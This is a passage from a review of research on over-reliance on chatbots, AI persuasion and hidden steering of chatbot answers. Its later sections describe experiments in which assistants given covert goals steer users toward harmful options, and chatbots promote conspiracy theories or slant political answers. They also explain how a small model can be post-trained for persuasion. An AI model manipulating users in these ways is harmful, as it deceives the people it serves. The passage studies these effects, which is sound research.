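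Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The researchers conclude that the assumption prompts reduced over-reliance most, but the difference was significant only compared with the "what if" prompts, not with having no prompts. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people given the assumption prompts were less likely to judge the drafts correctly than people given no prompts. The trial is therefore poor evidence that either kind of prompt helps.

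Whether it helps to think first also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time tended to write better critical-thinking essays if they worked alone before getting access to AI, while people who were short of time did better with AI from the start. For people with enough time, late access also reduced one-sidedness in favour of their own position compared with having no AI, so a chatbot can broaden people's thinking after they have done some thinking themselves.

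### Links to sources

Links make checking easier, since the user can open the evidence with a click. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. The answers had links, an explanation, both or neither.

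When answers came without an explanation, links reduced over-reliance from 78 to 68 per cent and under-reliance from 33 to 27 per cent. The links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones to a statistically significant degree, although the fall in under-reliance alone could be due to chance. When answers came with an explanation, links helped less, reducing over-reliance from 83 to 77 per cent and under-reliance from 22 to 20 per cent.

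Most of the participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who saw links but ignored them. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and they still got most of these questions wrong. Opening links increased the time spent on a question from about one minute to two.

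All the links in this trial led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Outside the laboratory, references can increase people's trust without giving them good reason for it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier findings that users tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but trust them less after checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that citations can increase trust when the support is weak. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, links made participants more confident in their final answer even when the chatbot was wrong.

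### Warnings, highlighted words and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other measures and reported both error rates. Nearly 400 Americans answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and then answered again. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning or calculation without the final answer.

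The table covers only cases where the advice conflicted with the person's first answer. In the counting task, any move towards the chatbot's number counts as following the advice, and the advice counts as wrong if following it would not have improved the person's estimate.

| Added to the advice | Logic: wrong advice followed | Logic: right advice rejected | Counting: wrong advice followed | Counting: right advice rejected |
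|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Warning | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

Everyone in this trial gave their own answer before seeing the advice, yet people who were then shown only the advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice on logic. Making people commit to an answer first is not enough to stop over-reliance.

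Only the plain warning significantly improved the balance between the two errors, and it did so only on the logic questions. With so many comparisons, this one modest improvement could be due to chance. Each participant also saw the warning only four times. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore constant warnings (alarm fatigue). ChatGPT displays a similar disclaimer, which regular users may already have stopped noticing.

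Highlighting and withholding illustrate the trade-off. Let q be the chance that the advice is right when it conflicts with the user's own answer. On the logic questions, highlighting stopped people from following wrong advice in 18 more cases out of 100, but made them reject right advice in 14 more. The net change in good decisions about whether to follow it, in percentage points, is:

18(1 − q) − 14q

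Highlighting leads to more good decisions only if the chatbot is right in fewer than about 56 per cent of such conflicts. If it were right in 90 per cent, highlighting would lead to about 11 fewer good decisions per 100. For withholding the answer, the break-even point is about 70 per cent. These thresholds are only illustrations, because the increases in rejected right advice on the logic questions could be due to chance. But they show how a measure that helps users of a poor chatbot can harm users of a good one.

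Highlighting improbable words can also mislead, because a word's probability doesn't establish whether it is correct. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. A display that marked uncertainty in the relations between parts of the answer led people to open fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have used the display instead of checking.

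According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a chatbot that expresses uncertainty in the first person can reduce users' reliance on its answers. But users will discount good and bad answers alike unless the chatbot hedges mainly when it is wrong.

A chatbot can also reply with questions instead of answers. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make users reason about an answer help them recognise flawed claims. These differ from clarifying questions, which only establish what the user wants. The extra effort may put some users off. When answers were withheld in the counting task and users had to complete the calculation themselves, many ignored good advice as well as bad, presumably because using it was too much work.

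### Teaching people about AI

One can also teach users how chatbots work and where they fail, instead of changing the interface. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes measures that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand the AI system and its reliability, and good teaching might do both.

Interviews by Kim and colleagues suggest that people's knowledge of language models affects how they read an answer. Many participants, especially those who knew little, took ChatGPT's explanation as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answer. Three more knowledgeable participants strongly disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". But the interviews do not show that more knowledgeable people accept fewer wrong answers.

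Experience alone does not seem to help much. In the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, people more familiar with generative AI were less likely to revise their first judgement of a draft. Bo and colleagues found that frequent users thought more highly of the advice but were no better or worse at deciding when to follow it. The doctors in Pakistan who scored worse when GPT-4o gave them errors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course made the drop in scores smaller. Marcoccia and colleagues list the effect of teaching as an open question.

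How well people check AI answers probably depends on what they have learned about chatbots' mistakes. Learning only that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong, so it may just replace over-reliance with under-reliance. People can better judge when to check if they learn something specific, such as that a model without web access is unlikely to give a small airline's current refund rule correctly. But specific lessons go out of date faster as models improve.

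### Costs in a commercial product

Users notice the inconvenience of a checking measure immediately but may never notice its benefit. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 times in 100 and makes users wait or give their own answer before it shows each of its answers. It interrupts them 100 times to prevent at most five errors, and they may not find out about the errors they avoided.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six design frictions, or deliberate obstacles, on 24 people doing short writing tasks. In one version, users had to draft their own reply before seeing the chatbot's. In another, the text disappeared after 15 seconds, and in a third the chatbot only asked questions. All six increased workload and time, but they also made people feel more ownership of their writing. The researchers had already rejected longer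 waits because these might feel punitive. They did not report how often people accepted wrong advice, so the trial is better evidence of the added work and time than of any benefit from these measures.

People's preferences also tend to be a poor guide to what prevents over-reliance. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who trusted the system more and wanted to use it more performed worse when it was wrong. Participants in the trial by Ghosh and colleagues found the "what if" prompts more helpful, although over-reliance was highest in that group. All three measures that Bo and colleagues tested made the advice seem less helpful. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with better ratings or more returning users would probably discard most of these measures, even if nobody there wanted users to be careless. It would be more likely to keep links,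 because users like them and rated even wrong answers as better justified when links came with them.

Hospitals, schools and law firms have more reason to accept the inconvenience, since they bear the consequences of mistakes. But most trials have tested decisions with right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that there has been less research on tasks such as writing, where people want AI to make them more productive and need to keep their flow.

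### Influence that checking does not reveal

All of these measures work best when a statement is false and the user can find that out. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a local council candidate whom the chatbot's operator wants to lose. The chatbot lists three unpopular votes the candidate cast, with links to the council's minutes, but leaves out all the popular ones. A resident who opens every link will find that each statement is true, and may trust the answer more. A reward for accuracy would not help, because there is no false statement to reject, and an accurate uncertainty display would show high confidence. Even if the stakes were high, checking the answer would help the resident very little, because it would reveal almost none of the slant.

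Deciding before reading the chatbot's answer would help a resident who already had a view of the candidate, but few people have one about an obscure local politician. Showing arguments for and against the candidate, which seemed to help in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, could reveal the missing votes, but the operator decides whether the chatbot shows those arguments. The operator can also choose the links and the questions. A question such as "Have you considered how the candidate voted on the library?" prompts the resident to think about only one vote.

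A resident who has a reason to look might find the missing information in a newspaper or through another company's chatbot, but would still not know why the first chatbot left it out. To learn that, the resident would need information about the operator that checking the answer cannot provide, such as the system prompt or who paid for it.

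## Open persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can also try to change someone's mind openly. A campaign might put one on its website to argue for a candidate, or a user might ask ChatGPT to argue against something they believe. The user can see which side the chatbot takes and can argue back. Most experiments on AI persuasion study such exchanges, and they leave little doubt that a few minutes of argument can shift people's opinions. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use and how much the shift depends on good reasons.

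### How researchers measure persuasion

In the standard experiment, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as that the government should provide a basic income. Researchers then randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for one side or to one that discusses a neutral topic, and ask for the rating again. Some teams ask a third time weeks later. Because ratings can drift without persuasion, researchers count only the difference between the two groups as the effect.

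Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average:

effect size = (change in persuaded group − change in neutral group) / standard deviation

If ratings rise by 12 points after the persuasive conversation and by 2 after the neutral one, the effect is 10 points. With a standard deviation of 25, that is 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 66th percentile. The 10 points are an average change in ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or a fifth may have moved 50 points and the rest not at all.

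The same shift in belief can also produce very different effect sizes, depending on how much participants' ratings vary. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points, an effect size of 1.06. This implies a standard deviation of about 11.4 points. It was that small because the experiment included only people who were unsure about the theory, so their first ratings were close together. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same shift would have been an effect size of about 0.48.

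### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of the subject. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes and seven exchanges, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent.

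The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one thing at a time. Persuasion is measured in points on the 0–100 scale, and accuracy is the share of checkable claims that an AI fact-checker rated as more accurate than not. The AI's ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

| What changed | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Rose with size among models with the same post-training |
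| Post-training for persuasion (open Llama models) | +2.3 | −2 percentage points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −13 percentage points |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 percentage points (GPT-4.5 and newer GPT-4o) |
| Information about the user | +0.4 | – |

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training mattered more. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet the difference in persuasiveness between them was more than twice the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

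To post-train models for persuasion, the team used a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion, rather than how much a rater would like it. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a freely available model, without the safeguards of a commercial one. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models.

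The researchers also tried eight prompts. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, shifted opinions less than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

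The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. But Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the models and prompts, not the number of claims, so other differences between the replies may have contributed.

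Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate (between six and seven claims), compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate (about one), in the average condition.

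The falsehoods were probably a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. On this evidence, a campaign would gain little by ordering its chatbot to lie, but it could spread falsehoods without meaning to if it optimised the chatbot for persuasion.

### Personalised arguments

Personalisation had little effect in these experiments, whether researchers gave the chatbot the participant's initial views or trained it on personal data. A smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had a more alarming result. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more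 with their opponent were 81 per cent higher when they debated GPT-4 with these details than when they debated a human without them. This is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive in 64 of every 100 comparisons that did not end in a tie.

This comparison combines the effect of the personal details with that of replacing a human with GPT-4. The uncertainty range is also wide, from 26 to 161 per cent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The result for interactive messages conflicts with Hackenburg's much larger comparison. The result for tailored messages is compatible with Hackenburg's effect of 0.4 points for personalisation, which an ordinary experiment could easily miss.

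Personal data may add so little because a chatbot can already adapt to what someone says in the conversation. If someone objects to a tax, the chatbot can answer that objection without knowing their age. But the experiments mostly tested personal data limited to basic facts and a few stated opinions. A chatbot that has stored months of someone's private conversations might find more information it could use.

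### Experiments with voters

Opinions about a presidential candidate are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The experiment had more than 2,300 participants and three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025). Support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than personality. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

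The shift reached double figures in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits the idea that people are easier to influence on matters they are unsure about. But people with strong views can be moved too. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

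The chatbots also changed stated voting intentions. In the United States, participants who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding differences for the leading candidates in Canada and Poland were between 6 and 10 points. Each chatbot's own effect was smaller, because these figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. In Canada, for example, support for Mark Carney differed by 8.4 points between the two groups, but the pro-Carney chatbot raised it by only 5.0 points from its starting level.

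Lin and colleagues also told some of the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the gain for Pierre Poilievre, Carney's opponent, from 7.2 points to 2.5, but made no detectable difference to votes for Carney. The researchers had told the chatbots to stay truthful, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. However, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

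According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing a speaker's aim is the usual protection against propaganda, but it did not stop participants from shifting their views.

### Newer models and expert persuaders

Several of the models in these experiments are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants typed to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI systems shifted participants' views on British policy by about 13 points. Ordinary people recruited online shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted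 them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

Debaters who then practised against the AI reached 9.7 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about 55 words and wait a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did. Normally it wrote almost 300 words at once. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which again suggests that AI systems persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly.

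The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation can therefore affect political opinions for months, but most of the effect disappears. Nobody has established whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or add to it.

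### Conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then answered their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that nine trials of such dialogues have since reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to new theories, for which a chatbot presumably has less settled evidence to draw on.

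Costello and Pelrine's team tested whether a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on arguing for the truth, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbot to lie in three of the experiments and later corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it.

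People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in either direction, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. These are only correlations, but the first supports the worry that uncritical trust makes people easier to persuade, and the second counts against the idea that exposure to chatbots makes people increasingly credulous.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The shift towards the conspiracy theory fell to 4.6 points, while the shift away from it stayed at 11.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory and often argued against it. The fourth experiment used newer models. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief in them by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised it by 16 to 23 points. A chatbot's persuasive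 ability can therefore favour the truth, but in these experiments that depended more on the developer or operator than on the listener.

### Whether persuasion can serve critical reasoning

A chatbot can correct a belief without improving the reasoning behind it. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because a chatbot sounded well informed has reached a better conclusion, but might have accepted the opposite conclusion just as readily. Critical reasoning should make people respond more to good evidence than to bad.

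In some ways, people do seem to weigh the reasons a chatbot gives them. Facts and evidence usually changed political opinions more than other techniques did. Very large changes of mind were also more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory than for one. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points away from the theory, whereas 7 per cent moved that far towards it. When a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. That correction came immediately and told people that the chatbot had misled them, so a newspaper's correction a week later might achieve much less.

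In the fourth experiment, participants drafted social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory made them much less willing to share posts that supported it, but arguments for the theory did little to make them more willing, even when they had come to believe it more.

But people were poor at judging whether the evidence was accurate. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Listeners may have drawn sensible conclusions from what they heard, but they had no practical way to check it during the conversation, because they heard 37 claims in about 14 minutes, or roughly one every 23 seconds.

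So a persuasive chatbot can give people better material for critical reasoning, provided its claims are true. None of these experiments tested whether participants became better at judging later arguments. To test that, researchers could have the chatbot debunk one theory, then show participants sound and unsound arguments about another subject and see whether they distinguish between them better than a comparison group does.

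### Outside paid experiments

In most of these studies, researchers paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen. Outside the studies, persuasion depends on people being willing to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent were requests for a voting recommendation. The share of users who discuss elections could be much larger, since someone who has 200 conversations a month would average one about elections at that rate. But the people who raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and their views tend to be harder to change.

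The effect of a persuasive chatbot on a vote depends heavily on how many people talk to it. In the same study, which was mainly about covert influence, some participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about a universal basic income. This moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, although they recognised very clearly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, it shifted support by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot had argued. If one voter in 20 had such a conversation, the overall result would move by about 1 point (0.05 × 21). If 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later, the shift would be about 0.4 points. That could still decide a very close vote, but many Americans have no firm opinion on a basic income, which may have made them easier to persuade.

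Competing messages would reduce the effect further. Participants heard one side for several minutes without rebuttal, whereas a voter also hears from friends, news media and the opposing campaign, which may have its own chatbot. Rival chatbots would partly cancel each other out if they were equally good and reached the same people, but not if only one side could afford the better model or if that model's developer refused to let it argue for the other side.

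*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conditions that changed attitudes most were not those that produced the most signatures, although 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other are too few to rule out a moderate link. Supplying information about the issue, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, so much of it came from mobilising supporters rather than changing people's minds.

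Signing a petition takes a minute and little effort. None of these studies checked how anyone voted, and an intention stated just after a conversation may not last until polling day.

### When persuasion comes closer to manipulation

Whether a chatbot manipulates people depends on how it influences them, which ratings taken before and after a conversation do not measure. A large change in those ratings is therefore not enough to show manipulation. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray of a broken wrist may raise the patient's belief in the fracture from 20 to 100 out of 100 without manipulating them. Small effects can also involve manipulation, as when a misleading advertisement shifts average opinion by one point by deceiving a few people.

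Persuading people with false claims is closer to manipulation because it uses their own reasoning to mislead them. Someone may weigh a chatbot's evidence carefully, draw the conclusion it supports and still end up with a belief they would reject if they knew the evidence was invented. The corrections in Costello's experiments suggest that this happened to many participants.

It also matters what the people behind the chatbot know and intend. A campaign that tells its chatbot to use facts, and does not realise that the chatbot's claims are becoming less accurate, misleads voters by accident. If the campaign discovers that three in ten of the claims are false and keeps the prompt because it wins votes, it knowingly exploits voters' inability to check them. The measured shift in attitudes could be the same 16 points in both cases.

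Accurate claims can also mislead. Costello's chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. They could choose suggestive facts and omit the context, as in the earlier example of the council candidate. A voter who knows that the chatbot speaks for a rival campaign at least has a reason to ask what it left out.

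## Hidden steering through suggestions, instructions and paid content

Voters expect a campaign's chatbot to take sides, but they do not expect this of an ordinary chatbot, so they have less reason to suspect a slant in its answers. Experiments show that a hidden slant can change what people write, which products they choose and what opinions they report. In a few documented cases, companies or their employees have deliberately slanted real chatbots, though nobody seems to have measured how much this changed people's views.

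### Where someone can tilt an answer

Someone who wanted voters to think badly of the council candidate in the earlier example could act at any of six points between the developer and the user.

The training data is the earliest point at which a chatbot's answers about a political candidate can be steered. If a model learns from ten hostile articles about the candidate for every friendly one, it becomes more likely to write hostile text. In post-training, the developer can reward answers that criticise the candidate or avoid the subject. The system prompt is much easier to change, and one added sentence affects every conversation from then on. If the chatbot searches the web before answering, whoever ranks the results decides which articles it draws on. The operator can also sell space in the answer or beside it. Finally, the interface's designers choose what appears around the text, such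 as suggested follow-up questions or words that complete the user's sentence.

Outsiders can influence some of these points by publishing text for chatbots to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in 33 per cent of test replies. Some replies cited the network's pages, so at least some of the claims came through web search. NewsGuard built the test around those claims, so ordinary users probably encounter them far less often.

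| Point of control | Who controls it | What a user can notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone whose published text the developer collects | Almost nothing | Outsiders have tried; effect uncertain |
| Post-training | The developer | Refusals, or the same gap on every attempt | Documented (DeepSeek) |
| System prompt | The developer and the business that deploys the chatbot | Nothing, unless someone publishes or leaks it | Documented (Grok) |
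| Retrieved sources | The search provider, the operator and website owners | The links, but not the pages left out | Documented (Pravda) |
| Paid placement | The operator and its advertisers | A label, if there is one | Labelled ads are in wide use; the evidence on hidden ones is experimental |
| Interface | The company that designs the product | The suggestions, but seldom their slant | Experiments only |

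A single user has almost no chance of detecting a slight tilt. Suppose a fair chatbot would favour each of two candidates in half of its answers, and someone changes it to favour one of them in 55 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need this many independent answers:

n ≈ (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

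The tester also has to know what a fair answer would be, which is much harder for real candidates than for this invented pair. And the test fails if the operator biases the answers only for certain users.

### Slanted writing suggestions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment to show that a slanted writing assistant can shift its users' views on a public issue. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on the now outdated GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences, much like the predictive text in an email program. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society in one group and bad in the other.

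Participants who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as those who wrote alone. In a later survey of their own opinions, 45 per cent of those with the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effects on opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, but they went in opposite directions, so the slant must have mattered and not just the presence of an assistant.

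Few participants noticed the bias in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10 per cent said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when the assistant agreed with their view, compared with 30 per cent when it disagreed.

Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. The slant affected fast writers more, but it also affected those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. The effect appeared from the first sentence instead of building up, which Jakesch and colleagues take as a sign that the assistant did more than supply convincing arguments. People may partly infer what they think from what they have just written.

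The researchers chose social media because few people have entrenched views on it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

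Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift, whether they were told before or after they wrote. In Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, a correction more than reversed the effect. One difference is that Costello's correction named particular false claims that participants could discard, whereas a writer who has spent five minutes putting an argument into their own words has no such claim to reject and may regard the argument as their own.

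Both studies measured attitudes soon after the writing task. Someone who uses a slanted assistant every day might shift further toward its slant, or might get used to its suggestions and ignore them.

### Assistants with hidden aims

In other experiments, people discussed a decision with a chatbot that had an undisclosed goal. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. They gave opinions on obscure political topics and divided a city's budget between services such as education and public safety. The opinions and budgets of those who talked to a slanted chatbot moved towards its slant, even when it went against their own party's. People who knew more about AI were affected somewhat less, but the link was weak. Most participants had probably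 never thought about topics such as a wildlife trade law of 1900, so the chatbot often helped them form an opinion rather than change one.

Personal decisions show a similar pattern. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people financial or emotional scenarios and one of three assistants. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option, and one had that aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

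| Assistant | Moved towards the harmful option: financial | Moved towards the harmful option: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Giving the model a hidden aim made a large difference, but supplying tactics as well added nothing. A language model can apparently pursue a goal effectively without being told how.

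Google DeepMind tested the same question on a much larger scale. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a covert goal and told not to deceive. For a second group, they also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics. The third group read information cards that favoured one side. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

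An AI system checked Gemini's replies on public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they had set only the covert goal. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but the more manipulative version was not significantly more effective than the other. On investments, the more manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. On supplements, only the more manipulative version reversed more beliefs than the cards did, and the version with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

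Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to predict how much influence a chatbot will have. The list of tactics also leaves out selective omission, so a reply that gave only the council candidate's unpopular votes, in a calm tone and with links, would count as free of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of influence "persuasive efficacy" because Gemini also gave ordinary reasons. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason for caution about all the American experiments described here.

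These experiments mostly measured the effect of a single session. In the study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion had little effect on political views, unlike the single open conversation about a basic income. Hidden persuasion may be weaker because a chatbot that has to seem neutral cannot argue as forcefully.

### DeepSeek and Grok

The clearest documented cases of political steering involve omissions in one chatbot and instructions to another. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) studied censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which describes that work, R1 responds to some sensitive political questions as if it had no information on the subject, although it does.

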